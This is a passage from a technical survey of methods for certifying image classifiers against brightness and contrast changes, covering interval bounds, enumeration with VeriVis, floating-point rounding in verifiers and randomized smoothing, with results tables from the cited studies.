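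These results contain little information about brightness. None of the tests varies brightness alone. In the first test, the settings of Yang and colleagues imply 3,200 pieces per image, the product of 20 for scaling, 80 for rotation, two for gain and one for the shift. The whole shift range also fits in one piece in the other two tests.

A separate comparison on CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, shows the effect of training more clearly because the same verifier checked every network.

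| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly rotated images | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| Adversarial training on rotated images | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Pixel-noise intervals around rotated images | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| Intervals computed from the rotation | 80.5% | 63.2% |

Training the network on rotated pictures made it accurate, but almost none of its predictions could be certified. The last method was 3.2 points less accurate than the first. In the tests with gain and shift, accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on MNIST and 1.9 on CIFAR-10, but the comparison networks in those tests had already lost some accuracy to adversarial training.

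The advantage of the last row over the third would probably be smaller for a brightness shift. A rotation changes pixels near edges much more than pixels in flat areas, so intervals of equal width fit it badly. Apart from clipping, a brightness shift that varies by ν around b gives every pixel an interval of radius ν, just as pixel noise of size ν around a lightened picture does. For brightness alone, the older method of interval training on randomly lightened and darkened pictures should therefore work about as well.

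Training with wider intervals usually raises certified accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy. In a test with rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, widening the intervals raised certified accuracy from 45.6% to 51.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 73.5% to 69.8%. Widening them further lowered both.

Interval training does not always reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues also trained networks to predict steering angles from road pictures, and interval training reduced the average error from 6.07° to 5.36°. For rotations of up to 2°, the average upper bound on the error fell from 97.56° to 8.05°. The ordinary network had been overfitting (learning details of its training pictures that did not apply to new ones). Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, reduced the average error even more, to 4.85°, but barely improved the bounds.

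### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs with different seeds produce different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, allowing five minutes for each image.

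| Dataset | Largest pixel change | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars pictures. Someone who chooses a network by its accuracy therefore learns almost nothing about how many of its predictions a verifier can certify.

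The size of the variation depends partly on the allowed change at which it is measured. On MNIST, the average certified share fell by about 59 percentage points as the allowed change grew from 0.006 to 0.008. When the share falls this steeply, networks that tolerate slightly different amounts of noise have very different certified shares at the same allowed change. A standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the allowed change.

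Le and Cao conclude that differences in random seeds could account for the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, the largest of which was 9.85 points. Their evidence is weak because they used ordinary training for their own networks. Melis and colleagues used certified training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and measured standard deviations of 0.15, 0.32 and 0.90 points for three methods, with three seeds per method. Variation of that size could still explain many recent gains, which are often below one point, but not the 9.85-point gain.

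Picking the best of several networks can also be unreliable. Le and Cao split their test images into two halves and compared the share of images certified in each. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so a network that did well on one half did well on the other. On the Mars pictures, it fell as low as 0.311. These tests all changed pixels independently, and nobody has shown that results for uniform brightness shifts vary as much. A certificate applies to only one set of weights, so a developer who retrains a network has to verify it again.

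### Removing the shift before the network

A simple calculation can make a network immune to unclipped brightness shifts without any special training. Before the first layer, subtract the image's own average from every pixel. A shift of b raises every pixel by b and the average by b, so

x + b − mean(x + b) = x − mean(x).

The network receives the same numbers at every brightness, up to rounding, so it gives the same scores. This certifies the prediction on every image for every β, whatever the rest of the network does.

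Many image classifiers already subtract an average, but usually one that doesn't remove a brightness shift. Yang and colleagues, for example, normalise their images with statistics from the training set. Those statistics are fixed, so the shift still reaches the network.

Pixel intervals cannot reproduce the proof. Take pixels of 0.6 and 0.4 with b between −0.1 and 0.1. The first pixel minus the average is

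x₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂,

which is 0.1 at every brightness. Interval arithmetic puts it in [0, 0.2], because it lets x₁ rise while x₂ falls. If the verifier first computes an interval for the average and then subtracts it, the result is even wider, [−0.1, 0.3].

The mismatch grows with the number of pixels. For an image of n pixels, the interval of each centred pixel has a radius of 2β(1 − 1/n), which is almost 2β for an MNIST digit. The subtraction therefore removes all the real variation but nearly doubles the width of the intervals that enter the network. A developer who runs plain interval bound propagation after adding this step could wrongly conclude that the subtraction made the network less stable. If the verifier instead writes each pixel as a formula in b, b cancels in the first step.

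Another way to obtain the same invariance is to require the weights of every first-layer filter to sum to zero, as an edge detector's do. *On sparse connectivity, adversarial robustness, and a novel model* (2020) describes this constraint and a version that subtracts the average from small patches of the image. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) only encourages the sums to be near zero, which significantly improved results on MNIST images with artificial brightness changes and fog, but not with random noise. Sums that are only near zero do not guarantee exact invariance. Even when the sums are exactly zero, the invariance can fail at the edge of the image, because many networks surround the image with zeros before applying their filters, and those zeros do not shift with b.

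### Removing a gain

Subtracting the image's average and then dividing by its standard deviation removes any positive gain as well. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, apply this step before networks that remove noise from images, then restore the original brightness and contrast. A classifier would not need the restoration, since it outputs a label rather than an image. The extra calculation took no measurable time on a GPU. Their program adds 0.00001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the gain cancels only approximately for nearly uniform images.

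Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, obtain invariance to gain by leaving out biases, the constants that units normally add to their weighted sums. Multiplying the image by a positive number then multiplies every weighted sum, ReLU output and class score by the same number, so the order of the class scores stays the same. The table gives the accuracy of networks with and without biases.

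| Dataset | With constants, original images | With constants, gain of 0.25 | With constants, gain of 0.1 | Without constants, any gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.10% | 67.10% | 24.16% | 89.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.62% | 19.86% | 4.16% | 67.33% |
| ImageNet | 75.37% | 66.72% | 47.27% | 73.82% |

Accuracy fell by 1.55 points on ImageNet and by less than half a point on the other two datasets. Ordinary networks whose training included dimmed copies of the images did about as well for gains from 0.25 down to 0.01, but without a proof that their predictions would hold. The constraint also rules out batch normalisation, a common component that rescales values inside the network with fixed statistics, so larger networks need a substitute.

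### Clipping and lost information

As with edge detectors, shifts no longer cancel exactly when pixels clip. Suppose two pixels are 0.95 and 0.55, so their centred values are 0.2 and −0.2. A clipped shift of 0.1 turns the pixels into 1 and 0.65, and the centred values become 0.175 and −0.175. The second pixel did not clip, but its centred value changed because the pixel rose by 0.1 while the average rose by only 0.075.

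We can bound the effect of clipping. If a lightening shift clips an amount cᵢ from pixel i, the centred value of that pixel changes by mean(c) − cᵢ. When 1% of the pixels clip and β is 0.1, mean(c) is at most 0.001, so the centred values of the other 99% change by no more than that. A verifier still has to check these small changes and the larger ones at the clipped pixels, but the set of possible inputs is much smaller than before. Clipping does not affect the guarantee for gain when a picture gets darker, because multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 never takes a pixel out of range.

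Darkening an MNIST digit clips it almost everywhere, because its background is black. Dividing by the standard deviation helps. If every pixel were exactly black or white, darkening by 0.1 would leave the background at 0 and lower the stroke from 1 to 0.9. This is the same as multiplying every pixel by 0.9, so the division would cancel it exactly. The cancellation is only approximate for real digits, which have some grey pixels at the edges of the stroke.

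Subtracting the average also discards information. A plain black picture and a plain white one both become all zeros, so a network that receives the result can't tell them apart. This is harmless if overall brightness has nothing to do with the label, but a network that must distinguish day from night may need that brightness. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the overall contrast too, and amplifies faint noise in a nearly blank picture to the strength of the detail in an ordinary one.

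The average also depends on the whole picture. If a white object covers a previously black tenth of the picture, the average rises by 0.1 and every other centred pixel falls by 0.1, although nothing else in the scene has changed. *Learning to Extract Motion from Videos in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) instead subtracts the average of the area around each pixel, which limits this effect to the object's surroundings. Subtracting a local average still cancels a uniform brightness shift, but it removes more of the picture, because the inside of any large, evenly coloured area becomes zero whether it is light or dark.

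## Checking every brightness level of a digital image

The methods so far let the brightness number b take any real value. But in an ordinary (8-bit) image file, each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255. A shift that turns one such file into another therefore moves the pixels by a whole number of levels, from −255, which makes any picture black, to 255, which makes any picture white. We can run the classifier on the picture under all 511 shifts. If the label never changes, the property holds for that picture. Otherwise, we know every shift that changes the label.

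Most pictures need fewer runs. If the darkest pixel has level m and the lightest has level M, every shift of −M or lower gives the same black picture and every shift of 255 − m or higher gives the same white one. That leaves 256 + (M − m) different pictures, or 396 for a photograph with levels from 60 to 200. A certificate for β = 0.1, which is 25.5 levels, takes 51 runs, one for each whole-number shift from −25 to 25.

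Our earlier test of the toy network was misleading because it covered only three brightness levels. The input pixels are 0.4 and 0.6, which are levels 102 and 153. If we run the network on all 51 shifts, the label changes only at shifts of 11 to 15 levels.

If the program rounds the result to whole levels, a fractional shift produces the same image as a whole shift unless it ends in exactly one half. For example, when b is 7.3 levels, every pixel moves by 7. But many programs round halves to the nearest even number, so a shift of 7.5 takes pixels of 2 and 3 both to 10, which no whole shift can do. Testing the half levels as well covers this case and brings the maximum to 1,021 runs.

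### Critical parameter values

Pei and colleagues built a tool called VeriVis on this idea in 2017. The values that need testing, which they call critical parameter values, form a finite list in increasing order. Any value between two neighbours on the list gives the same picture as one of them, so testing the list covers the whole continuous range.

VeriVis finds the list by working backwards from the values each pixel could end up with. It solves for the parameter that would produce each value and keeps the solutions within the allowed range. A shift of b moves a pixel from level p to level q when b = q − p. Both levels lie between 0 and 255, so b is always one of the same 511 whole numbers, however many pixels the image has. A larger image therefore doesn't need more runs.

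For rotation, by contrast, the number of places where a pixel can land depends on the image's size. To cover rotations of up to 2° in either direction, VeriVis has to check up to 95,496 angles for a 224 by 224 pixel image and up to 225,552 for a 299 by 299 pixel image.

The network plays no part in making the list, so a larger network makes each run slower but doesn't add runs. VeriVis doesn't need the network's weights, so Pei and colleagues could check the commercial image-recognition services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, which outsiders can only query over the internet. Interval bound propagation can't be used on these services because it needs the weights of every layer.

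### What VeriVis found

Pei and colleagues tested shifts from −100 to 100 levels, or about 0.39 in each direction on the scale from 0 to 1. They used ten random images per system and counted the shifts that changed the top label. For networks that steer a car, they counted the shifts that changed the steering output by more than 0.1. The last column below is the average divided by the 200 shifts tested.

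| System | Failing shifts per image, on average | Share of shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 21.6 | 11% |
| MobileNet | 23.2 | 12% |
| Inception-v3 | 39.0 | 20% |
| VGG-16 | 39.4 | 20% |
| VGG-19 | 42.3 | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.0 | 22% |
| Five commercial services | 25.4 to 100.5 | 13% to 50% |
| Four driving networks | 35.6 to 89.7 | 18% to 45% |

The first six systems are ImageNet classifiers from 2017 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones. The averages also don't show how failures are distributed across images. An average of 40 could mean that every image failed at 40 shifts, or that four in ten images failed at 100 and the rest never failed. The average pass rate of 31.7% reported in the paper comes from tests of blurring, reflection and two other changes on MobileNet, not brightness.

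VeriVis took 5 seconds to check one image on VGG-19, using a laptop with one graphics card. VeeP's average times ranged from half a minute to more than two hours per image, though on other networks and for real values of b. Much of VeriVis's speed comes from processing many pictures at once, which cut the time per picture from 103.9 to 5.9 milliseconds.

Pei and colleagues also ran a gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts the brightness in the direction that seems most likely to change the label. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many failing shifts. This ratio exaggerates VeriVis's advantage for certification, because a single failing shift is enough to refute the property. The more important difference is that when a gradient search finds no failing shift, one may still exist.

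The brightness shifts that caused errors followed no obvious pattern. When Pei and colleagues blurred an image for MobileNet, the label tended to stay wrong once the blur passed a certain size, but they found no such threshold for brightness. As with the toy network, it is therefore unsafe to test only the darkest and lightest pictures, or to search for a single failure point by repeatedly halving the range.

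### Whole levels and real numbers

Mohapatra and colleagues, by contrast, write that continuous changes such as brightness "cannot be enumerated", because b takes real values. They do use enumeration for moving a picture by whole pixels or covering part of it.

A proof for every real b also covers the whole levels, but a check of the whole levels can miss a label change between them. Suppose we raise the constant in class A's score in the toy network from 0.02 to 0.0295. The label now changes only when b is between 0.0495 and 0.0505, which is between 12.6 and 12.9 levels, so no shift by a whole level changes it. A complete verifier would correctly return "refuted" for real b, but the counterexample can't occur if the network only receives 8-bit images shifted by whole levels.

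Researchers have long treated pixel values as real numbers for convenience. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that pixel values in a valid image must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, and that earlier work had mostly ignored this. Its own attacks search over real numbers and then round the result.

Computers can't store most real numbers either. If a program converts the pixels to the scale from 0 to 1 before adding b, it usually stores b as a 32-bit floating-point number, and there are about 2.07 billion of these between −0.1 and 0.1. Checking them all on VGG-19, at 5.9 milliseconds each, would take about 141 days. Checking every number is practical for very small networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes running single-input networks on every 32-bit floating-point number from −2 to 3.

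### What intervals add

For a shift of an 8-bit image, intervals often don't save computation. One pass of interval bound propagation takes about as much work as two ordinary runs, so with β = 0.1, running the classifier on all 51 whole shifts takes less work than computing interval bounds on 26 pieces. On the AlexNetTiny photograph described earlier, VeeP would have needed about 80 pieces to cover a range that contains only 51 whole shifts.

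Checking gain takes many more runs. A pixel of level p becomes level q when the gain is q/p, and VeriVis has to test at most 32,512 such fractions to cover gains from 0.5 to 2. Testing them took 225 seconds per image on VGG-19. Through Google's service, at about 0.9 seconds and a tenth of a cent per query, it would have taken about eight hours and cost about $33 per image. Pei and colleagues left gain out of their tests of the commercial services because of the time and cost.

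That list of fractions is complete if the program drops the decimals after multiplying, but it can miss images if the program rounds to the nearest level. For example, a gain of 1.00249 turns pixel values of 200 and 201 into 200.498 and 201.5005, which round to 200 and 202. Only gains between about 1.002488 and 1.0025 produce that pair, and no fraction q/p with p up to 255 lies in that range. A safe check lists the gains at which some pixel lands halfway between two levels, then tests each of those gains and one gain between each neighbouring pair. This takes at most about 65,000 runs.

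The number of cases multiplies when several quantities vary at once. If the red, green and blue channels shift separately, there are 511³ combinations, or about 133 million. Checking them all with VGG-19 on the laptop would take nine days per image. Limiting each shift to 25 levels either way leaves 132,651 combinations, which would take 13 minutes.

Combining gain with shift gives up to 32,512 × 511 pairs, or about 16.6 million. VeriVis handles combinations by pairing every value on one list with every value on the other. This covers every case only if the program rounds after each step. For example, if pixels of 0, 1, 2 and 5 get a gain of 1.2 and a shift of 0.4 levels, with a single rounding at the end, they become 0, 2, 3 and 6. No gain and shift can produce that picture if the program also rounds between the two steps. If halves round to the nearest even number, a shift that ends in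 one half produces only even levels, and 3 is odd. Any other shift moves all the pixels equally. Since the 0 stays at 0, the gain must then take 1 to 2 or higher, so the 5 ends up at 8 or higher instead of 6.

Checking each change separately does not replace checking them together. When Pei and colleagues tested MobileNet on combinations of blurring, brightness changes and movement, they found more failures than the product of the separate counts.

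Pixel noise makes it infeasible to check every image. If each pixel of an MNIST digit can move one level up or down or stay the same, there are about 3^784 images, or 10^374, before any change in brightness. Intervals handle this case with no extra work because they bound all those images at once. Elboher and colleagues needed a verifier to test noise and brightness changes together on their runway classifier, which withstood brightness changes much better than noise.

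### Brightness changes before resizing

Most classifiers take small pictures, so a program first shrinks the photograph. If the brightness changes before that step, the check should shift the original file, then shrink and classify each version, because the order can affect the result. Suppose shrinking replaces two neighbouring pixels of 250 and 100 with their average, 175. Adding 25 before shrinking clips the first pixel at 255 and raises the second to 125, so their average is 190. Adding 25 after shrinking gives 200. The check still takes at most 511 runs, even if shrinking produces fractional pixel values, because each shifted file produces exactly one input.

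Fractional pixel values can make enumeration impossible when the brightness change acts on them directly. Balunovic and colleagues first rotate an image, which blends neighbouring pixels into fractional values, and then apply gain and shift without rounding. They note that enumeration would work if the set of possible images were finite, as in some earlier research, but in their setting it is uncountable.

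Rounding afterwards makes the set finite again but can leave it very large. Suppose two pixels have the values 100.2 and 100.4, which both round to 100. After a shift of 0.2 levels, the first still rounds to 100, but the second rounds to 101. Each pixel rounds up to the next level at its own value of b, so the number of pictures now depends on the size of the image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and each may change at a different point within every level.

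A camera has the same problem if the light changes before the sensor's readings are rounded, because the saved file no longer contains the fractions. A verifier can allow for them by letting each pixel vary by up to one level, about 0.004, in addition to the shared brightness shift. Half a level covers the unknown fraction in the original, and the other half covers the rounding of the new picture. The possible images then form a small box around each point on the brightness line. A verifier can bound the classifier's output over all of them, although there are too many to check one by one.

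### Rounding inside the network

Enumeration has the advantage of running the actual program, including its rounding errors, whereas most verifiers assume exact real numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about 24 binary digits, so the program rounds after nearly every operation. Szász and colleagues give an example in which the order of operations changes the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot hold 2²⁴ + 1, while subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1.

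Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and several other leading verifiers as assuming exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. Murray tested how much this matters on a different kind of certifier. It calculates a number L such that the margin changes by at most L times the distance between two images, and it certifies an image if the margin is greater than L times the allowed distance. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On MNIST the allowed distance was 0.3, which includes uniform shifts of up to two brightness levels.

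Murray searched for 8-bit images that would disprove a certificate on three ordinary networks, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found none. Murray then sabotaged the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors that can exceed the margin. The certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and 24 of those certificates were false. Similar sabotage produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

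The sabotaged MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before the sabotage, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The search could also have missed failures, so the true number of false certificates may be higher, and the clean result for the ordinary networks is evidence but not proof that they have none.

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on how they are run. One classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. They tested ten verifier set-ups on such networks, and all ten missed the network whose accuracy depends on arithmetic precision.

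The batch result also matters for enumeration, because VeriVis saves time by processing pictures in batches, while the deployed classifier may receive them one by one. Strictly speaking, an exhaustive check is valid only for the hardware, software and batch size that produced it. Even ordinary networks show small differences. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample sometimes gave different outputs on different hardware.

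It makes sense to record the labels and also the smallest margin over all the shifts. If that margin is far larger than any plausible rounding error, a change of hardware is unlikely to change the result. The 2026 competition rules give a rough idea of the size of such errors. Ladner and colleagues ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software and allowed an error of 0.0001 in the outputs. A counterexample that needed this allowance earned full points, but the organisers did not let it overturn another tool's proof.

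A verifier can also include rounding in its bounds. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if they follow its exact order of operations and rounding rules. This guarantee doesn't apply if the order is unknown or varies from run to run. Murray's own certifier requires a larger margin for each image to allow for rounding. The table compares this certifier with GPUPoly, the verifier that VeeP uses, on 32-bit networks.

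| Dataset | Murray's certifier, rounding ignored | Murray's certifier, rounding included | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, rounding included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |

The percentages are certified accuracy. The two tools certify different sets of images, so the two columns can be compared fairly only within the same tool. GPUPoly allows for rounding error in every multiplication, and these allowances grow from layer to layer until it can certify almost no images on two of the networks. Murray keeps the allowance small partly by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before the network is released and measuring the actual rounding errors. When the released network also runs in 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool loses any certificates.

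## Certificates that hold with high probability

A verifier that bounds every layer needs more computation as the network grows. VeeP, for example, used about 17 hours of GPU time per photograph on AlexNet. Randomized smoothing avoids computing these bounds. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of a picture and takes the most common label. A statistical argument then gives a range of brightness over which this vote cannot change. The certificate applies to the vote and has a small, known chance of being wrong.

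The original method adds separate random noise to every pixel. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) instead uses random transformations, such as changes of brightness and contrast.

### Voting over random shifts

For a pure shift, the program draws random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It adds each number to every pixel of a new copy of the image and runs the network on that copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the network is most likely to give such a copy.

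Let p be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and q an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Li and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier keeps its label for every shift b that satisfies

|b| < (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label probabilities add up to 1, so we can set q to 1 − p. The condition then becomes |b| < σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which requires p > 1/2.

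The proof uses the worst-case network, whose winning label would lose the vote at the smallest brightness increase. If the picture is brightened by b, the total shift of each copy is b plus a random number, so the bell curve of total shifts moves up by b. The network's label at each total shift stays the same, and only the chance of drawing that shift changes. The worst-case network gives the winning label at every total shift below some threshold and a rival label above it. For this network to give the winning label with probability p before the picture is brightened, the threshold must be at σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Brightening the picture by this amount centres the curve on the threshold and ties the vote, and no other network with the same p can reach a tie at a smaller increase.

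Suppose σ is 0.4 and the network labels 90,000 of 100,000 copies "dog". The true probability could be slightly below 90%, so the program uses a standard statistical lower bound, about 89.7%, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, and 0.4 × 1.265 is about 0.51, so the vote stays "dog" for every shift of up to 0.5 in either direction, if no pixel clips.

A larger σ widens the range for a given p but makes the copies harder to recognise. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy from 73.2% to 69.4%, and its certified accuracy for shifts of up to 0.4 from 70.2% to 67.6%.

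### Adding a gain

For brightness and contrast together, Li and colleagues change each pixel x to

e^(α₁)·(x + α₂).

The pixel first shifts by α₂ and is then multiplied by the gain e^(α₁), which is always positive. If random values ε₁ and ε₂ follow, the result is

e^(α₁ + ε₁)·(x + α₂ + e^(−α₁)·ε₂).

The exponents of the two gains add up, but the first gain also rescales the random shift. A gain of 2, for example, halves the shift's effect. The bell curve then changes its width as well as its position, so the simple formula no longer applies.

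Li and colleagues first calculate how far p could fall because of the change in width. They then apply the formula with the lower value, and replace |b|/σ by the combined distance

√((α₁/σ)² + (α₂/(e^(−α₁)·τ))²),

where σ and τ are the standard deviations of ε₁ and ε₂. On ImageNet both were 0.4. At that setting, certifying shifts of up to 0.4 requires the winning label to have a probability of about 84%. By their formulas, adding every gain from 0.6 to 1.4 raises the requirement to about 99.9%.

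The order of the two changes matters when reading the results. The theorem applies the shift before the gain, but the notes to the experiments describe the change as (1 + c)x + b, which applies the gain first. For a gain of 0.6 and a shift of 0.4, the theorem's order gives 0.6x + 0.24 and the notes' order gives 0.6x + 0.4. Getting 0.6x + 0.4 with the theorem's order would take a shift of 0.67, well outside the certified range.

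### Results on three datasets

Li and colleagues tested 500 images per dataset, using 100,000 copies of an image for each certificate. They trained the networks on randomly altered images, with an objective that favored giving every copy of an image the same label. The last column shows how an ordinary network of the same design performs when a program searches for harmful changes.

| Dataset and largest change | Smoothed, original images | Smoothed, certified | Ordinary network, under attack |
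|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shift 0.5 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, shift 0.4 | 87.8% | 87.0% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet, shift 0.4 | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| MNIST, shift 0.5 and gain 50% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, shift 0.4 and gain 40% | 86.8% | 82.4% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet, shift 0.4 and gain 40% | 72.2% | 61.4% | 0.0% |

For shifts on ImageNet, the strongest attack left the smoothed classifier with 70.4% accuracy. The certificates therefore missed at most 0.4 points of robust accuracy, or two of the 500 photographs. The ordinary network scored 74.4% on the original images, so smoothing and the special training together lowered accuracy by about two points. On one GPU, an ImageNet certificate took an average of 45 seconds for a shift and 326 seconds for shift and gain together.

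In the same study, DeepG certified at most 0.4% of MNIST images and no CIFAR-10 images for shifts and gains of up to 30%. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of smoothing, because Li and colleagues had trained their networks for exactly these changes, and DeepG ran on different networks.

Ordinary image files allow only 511 whole-level brightness shifts. Checking them all takes far less computation than classifying 100,000 random copies, and it certifies the original network with no sampling error. The brightness comparison also left out VeriVis, on the grounds that only moving a picture by whole pixels gives a finite number of cases, but brightness shifts in these files are finite too. Smoothing saves computation when gain and shift vary together, because enumeration can then take 16.6 million runs.

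Later methods extended smoothing to more kinds of change but barely improved these results. *GSmooth* (2022) reports a certified accuracy of 82.5% for contrast changes on CIFAR-10, against 82.4% for the method of Li and colleagues. *General Lipschitz* (2023), by Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, reports 69% for shifts of up to 0.4 on ImageNet, against 68% for the older method. The argument doesn't depend on the network's size or design, so it also applies to today's much larger classifiers, provided there is enough compute to run them 100,000 times per certificate.

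### What the certificate guarantees

The toy network from the start shows how far the smoothed classifier can differ from the original. It predicts class A at every shift except those between 0.04 and 0.06, where it predicts B. If σ is 0.1, a random shift has about a 7% chance of landing in that gap, so p is about 0.93. The formula then certifies the vote for shifts of up to 0.147. This certificate is correct for the smoothed classifier, even though the original network changes its label at a shift of 0.05.

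A developer who relies on the certificate must therefore deploy the vote and run the network many times for every prediction. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, likewise describes the certified model as one "re-construed" as a smoothed classifier.

Sampling can cause errors at two stages. When the program computes the certificate, its estimate of p may be too high. Li and colleagues limit this chance to 0.1% per image. The second error can occur when the program is in use, because the theorem concerns exact probabilities and the program only estimates them. Near the edge of the certified range, the winning label may be barely ahead. If its true probability were 51% against a single rival, a vote among 1,000 copies would go to the rival about a quarter of the time. A well-designed program abstains when the vote is this close.

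Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, measured how much the vote itself helps against gamma correction, which changes brightness by raising each pixel value to a power. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier was about as robust in tests as a single run of a network trained on gamma-corrected pictures. In that experiment, most of the robustness came from the training, and the vote made it possible to prove some of it.

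### Clipping and rounding

The proof requires two successive brightness shifts to have the same effect as a single shift by their sum. Clipping can violate this requirement. For example, brightening a pixel of 0.95 by 0.1 clips it to 1, and a random shift of −0.1 then takes it to 0.9. The two shifts sum to zero, so the pixel should have returned to 0.95.

Li and colleagues leave out clipping, so their certificates cover pictures that can hold values below 0 and above 1. If the program clips each copy after adding the random shift, we can treat the clipping as the first step of the network, and the proof still holds. But the proof does not cover a picture that was clipped before the program received it, as a lightened image file may have been.

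The certificate still holds for shifts too small to clip any pixel. A photograph with levels from 60 to 200 can darken by 60 levels or lighten by 55 without clipping, or about 0.24 and 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale. An MNIST digit has a black background, so the certificate covers no darkening of a saved file. The 98.2% in the table therefore cannot be applied to clipped shifts.

Another option is to treat the clipped amounts as pixel noise. Li and colleagues certify some combinations of rotation, brightness and noise, with the total size of the noise (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) limited to 0.05. A single value clipped by 0.05 reaches this limit. If 1% of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph are clipped by 0.1 each, the total size is about 3.9. Li and colleagues suggest adding the two clipping limits to the model as further parameters, but they leave this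 to interested readers.

For small brightness shifts of an image file, enumeration can certify the prediction without sampling error. Suppose the smoothed classifier uses only random shifts by whole levels. A range of β = 0.1 contains 51 possible images, and running the base classifier 511 times on each gives the exact vote. The full check takes 26,061 runs and accounts for clipping.

Gamma correction never clips, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a positive power keeps it in that range. But Muravev and Petiushko found that rounding to 8 bits between two corrections usually causes an error too large to ignore. They repaired the proof by adding pixel noise to every gamma-corrected copy and holding a second vote over the noise. The number of network runs is then the product of the two sample sizes, so they had to use fewer gamma samples. The network also had to withstand the noise,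 and together these changes significantly lowered certified accuracy. The repair also assumes a limit on the rounding error. They estimated this limit from training images and expected about one image in ten to exceed it.

### Noise shaped by similar pictures

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does not require the change to be specified in advance. For each picture, the method finds the 500 most similar training images and calculates the directions in which they differ most. It then adds random noise along those directions, with more noise in the directions where the images vary more. The certificate covers an ellipsoid around the picture that is long in the directions of large variation and short in the others.

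On photographs of faces, this noise changes features such as the mouth, hair and skin tone. Niazi and colleagues tested a smile-detection network on 100 faces, with 100 copies per certificate. At a noise setting of 0.5, the new method certified 92% of the faces correctly, compared with 45% for ordinary pixel noise. But at that setting the new method adds far less noise, about 30 units in total size compared with 194 for pixel noise. Niazi and colleagues therefore also compared the methods with equal amounts of noise, at a setting of 1.

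| Noise | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 47% |
| Equal in the directions found from similar images | 82% |
| Scaled to the variation in those directions | 86% |

Most of the improvement came from restricting the noise to the chosen directions. These percentages count every correct prediction with a certificate, however small the certified region, so they do not measure how many predictions are certified for a fixed range of change.

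The method does not certify a stated range of brightness or contrast. Five hundred images define at most 499 directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values, and the ellipsoid has no thickness outside those directions. A uniform shift changes every value equally. Unless that direction is a combination of the 499, the ellipsoid contains no uniform shift except zero, even if the similar images differ in brightness. The certificate also assumes the noise stays the same when the picture changes. A program that looked up similar images again for the lightened picture would use different noise, which the proof does not cover.

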